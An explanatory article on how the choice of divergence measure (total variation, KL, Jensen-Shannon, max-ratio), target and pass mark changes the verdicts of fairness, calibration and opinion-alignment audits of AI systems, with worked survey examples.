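# How the choice of divergence measure changes verdicts in AI behaviour audits

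## What an audit of AI behaviour compares

An AI audit checks whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for outside checks on the leading AI developers. Much of what it proposes to check is how a company runs itself, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An audit of behaviour is narrower and covers only a system's outputs.

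An auditor can identify some faults from a single output, such as a chatbot transcript that contains working malware, but others appear only across many outputs. There may be good reasons for a hiring tool to score one woman below one man, and one dry day doesn't show that a weather model was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain. To find a fault in either system, an auditor has to collect many outputs and compare their overall pattern with the pattern that should be there.

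Statisticians call such a pattern a probability distribution. It lists each possible outcome with its share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, the distribution is (0.60, 0.40). A score from 0 to 100 works the same way but needs a longer list.

In an audit of this sort, the auditor collects outputs, states a target distribution that the behaviour is supposed to match, chooses a divergence measure (a rule that turns two distributions into one number, which is zero when they are identical), sets a pass mark (the value beyond which the system fails) and gives a verdict. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives an example. A regulator wants a bank's credit model to approve two demographic groups at similar rates, so the auditor submits applicant profiles and records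 each approval or refusal. If p_a and p_b are the shares of the two groups that the model approves, the measure is the gap |p_a − p_b|, and the model complies if the gap is no larger than a tolerance δ, the pass mark. The verdict can also be inconclusive, because an auditor with a limited number of queries may run out before there is enough evidence to decide. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that this often happened with models whose true gap was close to δ.

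A model's "distribution" means little unless the auditor says how it was obtained, because the method of collecting outputs can affect how closely a model appears to match people. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 four-option survey questions on economic matters to six language models in two ways. First, each model played one respondent after another, and the researchers tallied the answers. Second, each model stated what percentage of people chose each option. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, came closer to the real survey when they played respondents. Models with further training as assistants generally came closer when they stated percentages. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests, found less of a split, since most models that did well one way also did well the other. But Centaur-70B, a model built for behavioural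 science, ranked second-best when the researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for the distribution.

### Three kinds of audit

Fairness audits compare the outputs for one group of people with the outputs for another. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as a first in the nation, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method for tools that score applicants. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants, works out what share of each group scored above it (the "scoring rate"), and divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the "impact ratio".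 In a made-up example from the Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit*, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women score above the median, which gives the women a ratio of 0.82.

The target for the women's scores is therefore the men's scores. The city's rule compares every group with the highest-scoring one, and the data determine which group that is. The ratio uses only one feature of the scores, the share above the median, so two groups could have the same share and still differ a good deal on either side of the median. Using a single feature is normal. Most group fairness criteria reduce to a comparison of two rates, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out, and a rate is the simplest kind of distribution, with only two outcomes.

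Calibration audits compare stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis and state its chance of solving each one before trying. On the 87 problems that passed their checks, its stated chances averaged 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%). Written as distributions over "solved" and "unsolved", the prediction is (0.617, 0.383) and the result is (0.103, 0.897).

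The target here is the record of what happened, so nobody had to write it down in advance, but somebody still had to decide what to include in it. Eight of the 100 problems turned out to have solutions already, and five had faulty statements. If all of these problems had been left in, the success rate would have been 13%.

Calibration is also different from accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 both scored 97.1% on a chart-reading quiz given to several models. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, almost equal to its score, while Fable 5's averaged 89.3%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and likewise found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

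Opinion-alignment audits compare a model's answers with a population's. Many follow the pattern set by *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, to nine language models. For each question, they took the probability the model gave each answer letter, rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1, and compared them with the answers of Pew's respondents.

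The survey answers came from Pew, but the researchers had to choose whose answers to use as the target. They used those of the whole US public and of 60 demographic groups, and treated alignment as something that "depends on who it is measured against". For example, a model cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. The survey's date also matters. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 survey, so some of the gap they measured may reflect a change in public opinion.

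A distribution also doesn't record who gave which answer. If half the respondents answer yes and half answer no, a model that plays each of them in turn can get every person wrong and still match the distribution exactly. Matching individuals and matching the distribution can also conflict in practice. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

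### Target, measure and pass mark

People who argue about an audit result are often arguing about three choices at once. The culture-fit example is simple enough to let us examine each choice separately.

If the auditor changed the target from men to all applicants, half of whom score above the median, the women's ratio would rise from 0.82 to 0.89. With men as the target, the auditor could also subtract one rate from the other instead of dividing, which gives a gap of 9.6 percentage points. The two measures can rank tools differently. A tool that selects 2% of men and 1% of women has a much worse ratio, 0.50, but a gap of only one percentage point. (Strictly, the impact ratio is not a divergence measure, because it equals 1 rather than 0 when two groups agree, but it serves the same purpose.) The verdict also depends on the pass mark. With men as the target and the ratio as the measure,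 the tool passes at 0.80 but fails at 0.85.

New York's Local Law 144 specifies the target and the measure but sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply with it without getting a verdict. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers must commission the audit and publish the ratios, but the law doesn't require them to take any particular action based on the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

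Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, make two separate criticisms of earlier opinion audits. The choice of measure can be arbitrary, and so can the decision about what value counts as large. They are right to separate these problems, since solving one doesn't solve the other. Everyone might agree on a measure and still not know whether 0.15 is a large value. A regulator might also announce that it will tolerate a gap of 5% without specifying how the gap is to be measured.

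Reporting every measure and letting readers decide does not help either. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) observe in *Measuring the right thing* that somebody still has to say which measure matters for the case at hand, and that this takes an argument about values as well as statistics.

### Samples and sampling error

So far this section has assumed that the auditor knows the shares. Usually the auditor has only a sample of the far larger number of outputs that the system could produce. Samples are small because outputs cost money. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* explains that a single record may involve generating an input, running the model, and paying a person to judge the result.

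The share in a sample will differ somewhat from the true share by chance, and this difference is called sampling error. A fair coin tossed 76 times should give about 38 heads, but in roughly one in five such runs it gives 34 or fewer. In the culture-fit example, 34 of the 76 women (44.7%) scored above the median. That result is quite compatible with a tool that would, over thousands of women, score half of them above the median.

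Statisticians usually express sampling error as an interval. For the nine solved problems out of 87, Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5%. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Some of the problems were solved with similar proofs, so the 87 results were not fully independent and the interval should probably be a bit wider, but it would have to be much wider to include 61.7%.

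To halve the sampling error, an auditor needs about four times as many outputs. The target can also be a sample. When the city's example splits the culture-fit scores by sex and ethnicity together, the highest scoring rate is 75%, shared by 16 Hispanic or Latino men and four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. The second group's rate, which helps set the standard for everyone else, rests on three men out of four. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four people among 168 are just over that. The city has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, so the auditor has to say how much of a ratio could be due to chance.

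Santurkar and colleagues avoided sampling error for the model by reading its probabilities directly instead of drawing answers from it. Their human targets were still samples, though typically of thousands of people. A larger sample would not correct a target that is out of date or describes the wrong population.

### One question, three models

One survey question that Hong and colleagues used asks people how safe their local community is from crime. Its four answers are ordered from "very safe" to "not at all safe". In the invented example below, the first row gives the target shares from a survey of a town, and an auditor compares three models with them. The numbers are assumed to be exact, as if each model had answered enough times to make sampling error negligible.

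| | Very safe | Somewhat safe | Not too safe | Not at all safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Model A gets the middle of the scale exactly right, but it gives "very safe" too seldom and "not at all safe" too often. In effect, it moves some of the town's residents from one end of the scale to the other.

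Model B gives the answers on the unsafe half of the scale as often as it should. On the safe half, it gives "very safe" only half as often as it should and gives "somewhat safe" instead, so many of its answers are wrong, but each by only one step on the scale.

Model C matches the target on the first two answers, but it answers "not too safe" where the target answers "not at all safe". As with Model B, the shift is one step, and it affects fewer answers. But Model C never gives one of the four answers, "not at all safe", although one in ten real residents does.

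Which model is worst depends on what the results are used for. B would most mislead someone who wants to know how many residents feel very safe. A police department looking for the residents who feel least safe would find too many with A and none with C, and it is not obvious which mistake is more harmful. The common divergence measures do not resolve this, because they rank the three models differently.

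## Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences between two distributions, taken answer by answer. If P is the target distribution, Q is the model's, and x runs over the possible outcomes, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

On the question about local crime, Model A's share of "very safe" answers is 0.08 too low and its share of "not at all safe" answers is 0.08 too high. These differences add up to 0.16, and TV is half of that, 0.08. Model B is off by 0.20 on each of two answers and Model C by 0.10 on each of two, so their TVs are 0.20 and 0.10. By this measure, A is the best of the three and B is the worst.

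The formula halves the sum of absolute differences because probability missing from one answer must appear on another, so the sum counts it twice. With the half, TV is the smallest share of probability that must move to make the two distributions equal. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) notes that some authors leave the half out, which doubles every value. An auditor who borrows a pass mark of 0.10 from another audit should check which version that audit used.

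When there are only two outcomes, TV is the difference between two rates. The gap in approval rates in the bank example is therefore a TV, and so is the 0.514 gap between ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's average stated chance of solving a problem and its actual success rate.

### The largest gap on any event

An event is any set of outcomes, such as "very safe or somewhat safe". Four answers make 16 such sets, counting the empty one. For each set, an auditor could find the gap between its probability under the target and its probability under the model. The largest of these gaps is also the TV.

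The set E that makes P(E) − Q(E) as large as possible contains every answer that is more probable under P than under Q. It leaves out every answer that is less probable under P, since including one would shrink the gap. The gap on this set is the total amount by which P exceeds Q. Both distributions add up to 1, so P must fall short of Q by the same total on the remaining answers. The two totals together make up the sum of absolute differences, so each is half that sum, which is the formula above.

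For Model B, the set with the largest gap is "very safe" alone, with 0.40 in the target and 0.20 in the model. There is no gap on "very safe or somewhat safe", because both distributions give it 0.70. A newspaper that only wanted to report how many residents feel safe would therefore get the right figure from Model B, despite its TV. TV is the worst case over every yes-or-no question about the data, and a particular user may care about only one of them.

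TV is also the share of pairs that disagree when each resident is paired with one of the model's answers so that as many pairs as possible agree. With Model B, at most 80 of 100 residents can be paired with an answer that matches their own, so the TV is 0.2.

### The guarantee for bounded harms

Suppose an auditor gives every output x a harm score h(x) between 0 and 1. The difference in average harm between P and Q is Σ h(x)(P(x) − Q(x)). This is largest when h is 1 on every output where P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals the largest gap in probability on any event, which is TV. So average harm under P and Q differs by at most TV, whatever the harm scores are.

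An auditor can use TV without knowing the harm scores in advance, which is probably the best reason to use it in an audit. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same property to compare companies that serve the same language model on different hardware and software, which can change its outputs. If the TV between two services' answers to a set of prompts is 0.02, their expected scores on any test that uses those prompts and marks answers from 0 to 1 differ by at most 0.02.

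The guarantee is an upper bound, and the actual difference can be much smaller. Suppose the town council scores each answer for how much help the resident needs, with 0 for "very safe", then 0.2, 0.6, and 1 for "not at all safe". The average need is 0.28 in the target, 0.36 in Model A, 0.32 in Model B and 0.24 in Model C. Model A has the smallest TV but the largest error on this score, 0.08, which is the most that its TV allows. Models B and C are each off by 0.04. A low TV rules out a large error on any possible score, but a high TV only means that the error is large on some score, which may not be one that matters to the council.

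### Why recent benchmarks use it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how well models reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats and Republicans, and scored each model by its average TV over questions and groups. They considered KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, and rejected it because it can be infinite. Their example has three possible answers:

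| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.05. The KL divergence from P to Q is infinite because it includes the term 0.05 × log(0.05/0).

Zeros like this are common in opinion audits. Sometimes no respondent chooses a particular answer. Meister and colleagues also had models write sequences of 30 answers, and a model that gives an answer 5% of the time, independently on each draw, will leave it out of about one sequence in five. It would be odd for a model's score to become infinite because of that.

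This is a good argument against using plain KL on small samples, but a weaker one for Meister and colleagues' further claim that the two distributions in the example are "very similar". Q has lost a view that one person in 20 holds. A model with shares of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would also have a TV of 0.05, but it would have kept all three views. Someone could reasonably think Q is worse, yet TV gives both the same score. Meister and colleagues don't present TV as suitable for every purpose, and they warn that a one-size-fits-all metric "may be more harmful than helpful".

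Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human behaviour into one benchmark and based its score on TV. They too wanted a measure that stays finite when a model gives zero probability to something people do. They also wanted it to be symmetric, so that the order of the two distributions makes no difference, and bounded between 0 and 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a relative of KL, also has these properties and gave similar results when they checked. They preferred TV because it is easier to interpret, as the largest possible error in a probability. Their reason for choosing it over JSD is thus mostly convenience, which has some value when regulators have to read the result.

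*Beyond Facts* (2026), which tests how well models estimate distributions from what they read, adds that TV does not depend on the number of answer categories. This is true of its range, but the same value can mean quite different things on different questions. In a survey example from Meister and colleagues, 95% of respondents in Pakistan called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, and the other three options got 1% or 2% each. An uninformed guess of 25% for each option has a TV of 0.70 there. On the crime question, the same guess has a TV of only 0.20, no worse than Model B's.

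SimBench deals with this by comparing each model with the guesser. If U is the distribution that gives every option the same share, the basic score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

Model A would score 60, Model C 50 and Model B 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the guesser's average TV over the whole dataset, because the formula is undefined when people's answers are evenly split. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, so on average their answers were further from people's answers than the guesser's were.

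A TV computed from a sample also tends to be too high, because the formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so chance differences can't cancel out. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an average TV of 0.115 from it. GPT-4's TV was 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Some of that difference may come from the small number of draws, since stated percentages involve no sampling.

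TV is even harder to estimate for long outputs. The KL between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected KLs at each token (a word or piece of a word), so it is fairly easy to estimate one step at a time. TV does not split up this way, which according to Price and colleagues is largely why people who compare language models have kept using KL. When a service reveals its next-token probabilities, their method needs a number of queries proportional to n/ε², where n is the length of the text in tokens and ε is the error allowed. For texts of 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.05, that is 400,000 queries multiplied by some constant.

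### When the shares do not add up to 1

The two definitions of TV agree only if both sets of shares add up to 1. Auditors can accidentally break this condition when they read a model's probabilities for the listed answers but the model gives most of its probability to something else, such as the start of a sentence.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports a case of this. The base model gave almost no probability to any listed answer, so each difference in the formula was about as large as the target share, and half the sum was about 0.5. A model that confidently chose an answer nobody gave would have scored 1, so the base model looked better than it should have. After fine-tuning, the model gave the listed answers much more probability, but its average TV was still 0.45.

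An auditor can rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, as Santurkar and colleagues did, or add "anything else" as an extra answer. With the extra answer, the base model's TV would be close to 1. With rescaling, the TV could be almost any value, because it would depend on the tiny probabilities of answers the model hardly ever gives.

### Distance and spread

TV does not depend on how far apart the answers are. If Model A had moved its 0.08 only one step, from "very safe" to "somewhat safe", its TV would be the same. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore also reported Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. TV's limitation does not matter when the answers have no order, as with religious affiliation.

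TV also doesn't depend on how an excess is spread. In an example adapted from Gibbs and Su, a chatbot should recommend ten equally good plumbers equally often. One version recommends a single plumber 60% of the time, four others 10% each, and the remaining five never. Another version recommends five plumbers 20% of the time each and the rest never. Both have a TV of 0.5 from the target, although the first gives the whole excess to one plumber.

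### Rare but grave outputs

Suppose a chatbot behaves exactly as it should, except that one output in 1,000 gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Since the other 999 can be paired with identical outputs from the target, its TV distance from the target is at most 0.001. It would easily pass an audit that allows a distance of up to 0.01. If it gave a million answers a day, about 1,000 of them would contain the instructions.

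Price and colleagues count a version of this insensitivity as an advantage. TV barely changes if a company filters out swear words, whereas KL can become infinite. This makes TV a sensible choice for a customer who wants to know whether a cheap service is roughly the same as an expensive one, but a much less sensible one if the rare outputs are the reason for the audit.

An auditor using TV can treat severity separately from probability and weigh it afterwards, but this leads to pass marks that are hard to use. If the worst output does damage M, average damage differs by at most M × TV. With M at $10 million and a TV of 0.001, the difference could be as much as $10,000 per output. To guarantee a difference below $1 per output, the auditor would need a TV below one in 10 million, which no realistic sample could confirm. Even if one output in 1,000 is bad, the auditor needs about 3,000 outputs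 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

The more practical form of the reply is to test for grave outputs with prompts designed to produce them, set a separate tolerance for those outputs, and use TV for everything else. This works for harms the auditor can name in advance. Auditors who do this accept that a low TV should not clear a system by itself when a single output could be catastrophic.

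### Continuous scores

If a hiring tool gives three men scores of 50.1, 60.1 and 70.1 and three women scores of 50.2, 60.2 and 70.2, the TV between the two sets is 1, the maximum, even though hardly anyone would call the scores different. No score appears in both sets, and the event "the score ends in .1" has probability 1 for the men and 0 for the women.

Gibbs and Su point out that two distributions that each sit on a single point have a TV of 1 unless the points coincide, however close they are. The TV between a discrete distribution and a continuous one is also always 1. Any finite sample is discrete, so every system, including a perfect one, would fail a raw comparison with a continuous target.

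The usual remedy is to sort the scores into bins and compare the share in each. The men and women above have a TV of 0 with boundaries at 50, 60 and 70, but one-third with boundaries at 50.15, 60.15 and 70.15. New York's scoring rate in effect uses two bins, split at the median. Merging bins can never raise the TV, because any event defined by the merged bins can also be defined by the original ones. A company that chooses its own bins can therefore lower its TV by merging them, which is a good reason for the auditor to fix the boundaries before anyone sees the scores.

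## KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Total variation distance ranks Model C above Model B, although Model C never gives an answer that one resident in ten gives. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) reverses their order. If P is the target distribution and Q is the model's, then

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. An outcome that has zero probability under P adds nothing to the sum. On the question about local crime, KL is 0.030 for Model A, 0.124 for Model B and infinite for Model C, because C's sum includes the term 0.10 × ln(0.10/0).

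### Evidence per observation

Suppose an analyst receives answers one at a time from the town's residents, without knowing whether they come from residents or from Model A. A "very safe" answer is 1.25 times as probable from residents (0.40) as from Model A (0.32), so it is evidence against Model A, with a weight of ln 1.25, or 0.223. A "not at all safe" answer is 1.8 times as probable from Model A, so it is evidence for Model A, with a weight of −0.588. The two middle answers have a weight of zero because Model A gives them as often as residents do. Residents give the first answer 40% of the time and the last 10%, so the average weight is 0.40 × 0.223 − 0.10 × 0.588 = 0.030, which is the KL divergence.

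KL is therefore the average evidence per observation against the model's distribution when the observations come from the target. The weights add because they are logarithms. If one answer is twice as probable under the target and the next is three times as probable, the pair is six times as probable (ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6). *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that the average weight converges to KL over a long run of independent observations. The analyst needs about 37 residents' answers (ln 100 divided by 0.124) to make them 100 times as probable under the target as under Model B, and about 150 for Model A. A single answer of "not at all safe" rules out Model C, and getting one should take about ten answers.

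This makes KL convenient for comparing models. The average evidence for one imperfect model over another is the difference between their KLs, so each resident's answer favours A over B by about 0.094. The target's own probabilities cancel out of that difference. An auditor can therefore rank models by the average log probability they give to real people's answers, without estimating the target distribution at all. (With the sign reversed, that average is the log loss used in calibration audits.)

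A small KL also limits how wrong a model can be on other measures. To find out whether language models' answers are less varied than people's, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They proved that this chance differs between target and model by at most the square root of KL. Two residents of the town match 30% of the time and two answers from Model B match 34% of the time, a gap of 0.04, while the theorem's upper limit is 0.35. The limit is useful only when KL is tiny, since guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 would require a KL below 0.0025.

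### The order of the two distributions

KL changes when the two distributions swap places:

| | KL(target, model) | KL(model, target) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Model B | 0.124 | 0.117 |
| Model C | infinite | 0.122 |

KL(target, model) averages over people's answers, so it grows quickly when the model rarely gives an answer that people do give. KL(model, target) averages over the model's answers, so it grows quickly when the model gives answers that people rarely or never give. Under KL(model, target), Model C's missing answer adds nothing to the divergence, which comes only from Model C giving "not too safe" too often.

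The ranking is the same in both orders here, but a verdict might change. With a pass mark of 0.12, Model B fails in the first order and passes in the second. Hong and colleagues object to KL in opinion audits because swapping the human and model distributions could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people.

The two values can also be much further apart. *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (Osaki, 2026) gives an example with ten categories, where one distribution puts 25% of its probability on the third category and the other puts one in a million there. If the first is the target and the second is the model, KL(target, model) is 2.934 and KL(model, target) is 0.351. The third category contributes about 3.11 to the larger figure, and the other nine reduce it slightly. The model gives more probability than the target to each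 of those nine, and it is the broader of the two by a standard count of "effective" categories (4.8 against 4.1). A larger KL(target, model) therefore does not show that the model's answers are narrower than the target's.

In its usual order, KL(target, model), KL is good at catching rare omissions but poor at catching rare additions, so the common description of it as sensitive to rare outcomes is only half true. For the chatbot that gives nerve-agent instructions once in 1,000 outputs, KL(target, model) is about 0.001, as low as its TV, because the chatbot still gives everything in the target almost as often as it should. KL(model, target) is infinite, but only because the target never includes the instructions. If the target included them once in a million outputs, KL(model, target) would be about 0.006, which few auditors would notice.

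### Replacing zeros

The usual way to avoid an infinite KL is to replace the zero with a small number and rescale the shares to add up to 1. For Model C, the result depends on the number:

| Replacement for Model C's zero | KL(target, Model C) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.07 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.99 |

Model B's KL is 0.124, so Model C is better than Model B with a replacement of 0.02 and worse with 0.01, with the order switching at about 0.015. Making the replacement smaller doesn't bring Model C's KL closer to a "true" value, because each tenfold reduction adds another 0.23.

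Published studies use very different smoothing amounts. To compare the topics of papers on several preprint servers (sites for research papers that have not yet been reviewed), Osaki mixed a small uniform share into each server's distribution, which set a floor of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for every topic. Osaki also repeated the calculation with other amounts, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that language models state with those they follow in particular situations, adds 0.001 to the denominator. Without rescaling, this gives two identical distributions a score slightly below zero.

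*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) tests ways of making AI agents answer a long-running survey as its real respondents did. Its KL values range from about 2 to 16. In natural logs, a KL of 16 is possible only if some answer is at least e¹⁶, or about nine million, times as probable under one distribution as under the other. A survey of ordinary size has too few responses to produce such a ratio from counts alone, so the largest values probably depend heavily on how zeros were handled. The handling of zeros may not have determined which method won, though, because with two of the three language models, the method with the lowest KL also came first on the study's three other measures.

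A less arbitrary approach is to add a fixed number γ to each count before working out the shares. In the version that *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) describes, an answer that occurs nᵢ times among n answers to a question with K options gets the share

(nᵢ + γ) / (n + Kγ)

Suppose Models B and C each gave 30 answers in the proportions above, and the auditor adds 1 to each count. C's KL is then about 0.07 and B's about 0.11, so C scores better. With 300 answers in the same proportions, C's KL rises to 0.26 and B's to 0.12, so C scores worse. The verdict reverses because 300 answers without a single "not at all safe" are much stronger evidence than 30 that the model never gives that answer. A fixed floor does not account for this difference. The auditor still has to choose γ, but the choice matters less as the sample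 grows, provided the model does sometimes give the answer.

Rounding can also produce zeros. The formula that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities should never give exactly zero, but computers round the smallest values down. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which studies how to find the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour, reports infinite KL values for the small model Pythia-160M because of this rounding. It left KL out of its main results, though its KL experiments pointed to the same conclusions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice TV.

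### Small samples

Even a perfect model can get an infinite KL. If a model gave "not at all safe" exactly as often as residents do, a sample of 30 answers would still contain no such answers about one time in 24. Some chance of this remains at any sample size, so the expected KL is always infinite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) describes this as an infinite bias.

Replacing zeros makes the estimate finite but not necessarily accurate. Suppose 10% of people give an answer that one model gives once in a million times and another gives once in a trillion. A sample of 1,000 answers from either model would almost certainly not include it, yet the two models' KL divergences differ by 1.38. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves more generally that, in the worst case, no method can estimate KL reliably from samples unless the auditor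 can assume a limit on the ratio between the two probabilities.

These problems mostly disappear when the auditor can read the model's probabilities directly and has a large sample of people. KL then has an advantage over TV in audits where omissions matter. If the town wants to use simulated residents to plan services for people who feel unsafe, Model C is useless, and KL correctly ranks it last. KL is a poor choice when the auditor has only a few dozen sampled answers per question, because the result may depend more on how the auditor handles zeros than on the model.

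### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. If M = ½(P + Q), then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The average of P and Q gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it. So no ratio in either sum can exceed 2, and the JSD can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. It reaches ln 2 when P and Q have no outcomes in common. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the JSD.

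In natural logs, JSD is 0.008 for Model A, 0.030 for Model B and 0.040 for Model C. Like KL, JSD ranks Model C worst, but it can be computed without replacing any zeros.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, chose JSD over KL because it is symmetric and bounded. When they still got infinite values, which they attributed to numerical errors, they added 10⁻¹⁰ to every probability and rescaled. This is harmless for JSD. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ to Model C's shares leaves its JSD at 0.040 but changes its KL from infinity to 1.99.

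JSD's drawback is that it barely distinguishes an answer a model gives very rarely from one it never gives. If Model C gave "not at all safe" once in 1,000 answers, its JSD would fall only from 0.040 to 0.037. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier et al., 2026) found that a measure that penalises errors on rare answers more heavily ranked models quite differently.

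### Log bases and square roots

Two papers can both report "Jensen-Shannon" and mean different numbers. Some use natural logs and some use base 2, which divides every value by 0.693 and makes the maximum exactly 1. Others take the square root and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance. Unlike JSD, this is a distance in the mathematical sense, since going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The same three models get these scores:

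| | JSD, natural log | JSD, base 2 | Distance, natural log | Distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Model B | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| Model C | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.199 | 0.239 |

With a pass mark of 0.10, all three models pass on JSD, whether it is computed with natural or base-2 logs. On the Jensen-Shannon distance, only Model A passes with natural logs, and no model passes with base-2 logs. An auditor who takes a pass mark from another paper without checking which formula that paper used could reach any of these results.

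Differences in log base can cause confusion even within a single paper. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes differed from one another by a JSD of 0.36 to 0.50 in natural logs. In a separate check, two ways of getting the distribution from the same model differed by 0.64 in base 2. That equals 0.44 in natural logs, which is inside the range for model size. A reader who missed the change of base could conclude that the method of asking matters more than the size of the model. Huang and colleagues do state which scale each table uses, and they warn that divergences and distances are not directly comparable.

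KL also depends on the base of the logarithm. The worked example in *Alignment Revisited* has a KL of 0.1111 in base 10, which would be about 0.256 in natural logs.

Changing the log base multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can't change a ranking. Taking the square root of the JSD, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, can't change the ranking on a single question but can change it when the auditor averages over several. Suppose one model has a JSD of 0.04 on each of two questions, while another has 0 on the first and 0.09 on the second. The first model has the lower average JSD (0.040 against 0.045), but the second has the lower average distance (0.15 against 0.20). Compared with averaging JSDs, averaging distances favours a model that does very well on most questions and badly on a few.

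Small values can mislead even when the formula is right. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) treats a JSD of 0.011 to 0.023 as "essentially the human distribution". By that standard, Model A would count as essentially human in either log base, although it nearly doubles the share of residents who feel "not at all safe".

### The largest ratio

KL and JSD are both averages, so a large error on a rare outcome can disappear among small errors on common ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, considered a measure that does not average at all. It takes the log of the largest ratio between the two probabilities, in whichever direction is larger, over all outcomes:

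D∞(P, Q) = max over x of ln max{P(x)/Q(x), Q(x)/P(x)}

For Model A, the largest ratio is 1.8, on "not at all safe", so D∞ is 0.588. For Model B, the largest ratio is 2, on "very safe", so D∞ is 0.693. For Model C, both are infinite.

To make a system treat similar people similarly, Dwork and colleagues required the gap between the outcome distributions for two people to be no larger than the distance between the people, on a scale that society or a regulator has agreed for the task. They first considered TV as the measure of the gap, but TV never exceeds 1, so the scale has to put very different people at a distance close to 1. D∞ has no maximum, so very different people can be far apart, and the rule then hardly constrains how differently the system treats them.

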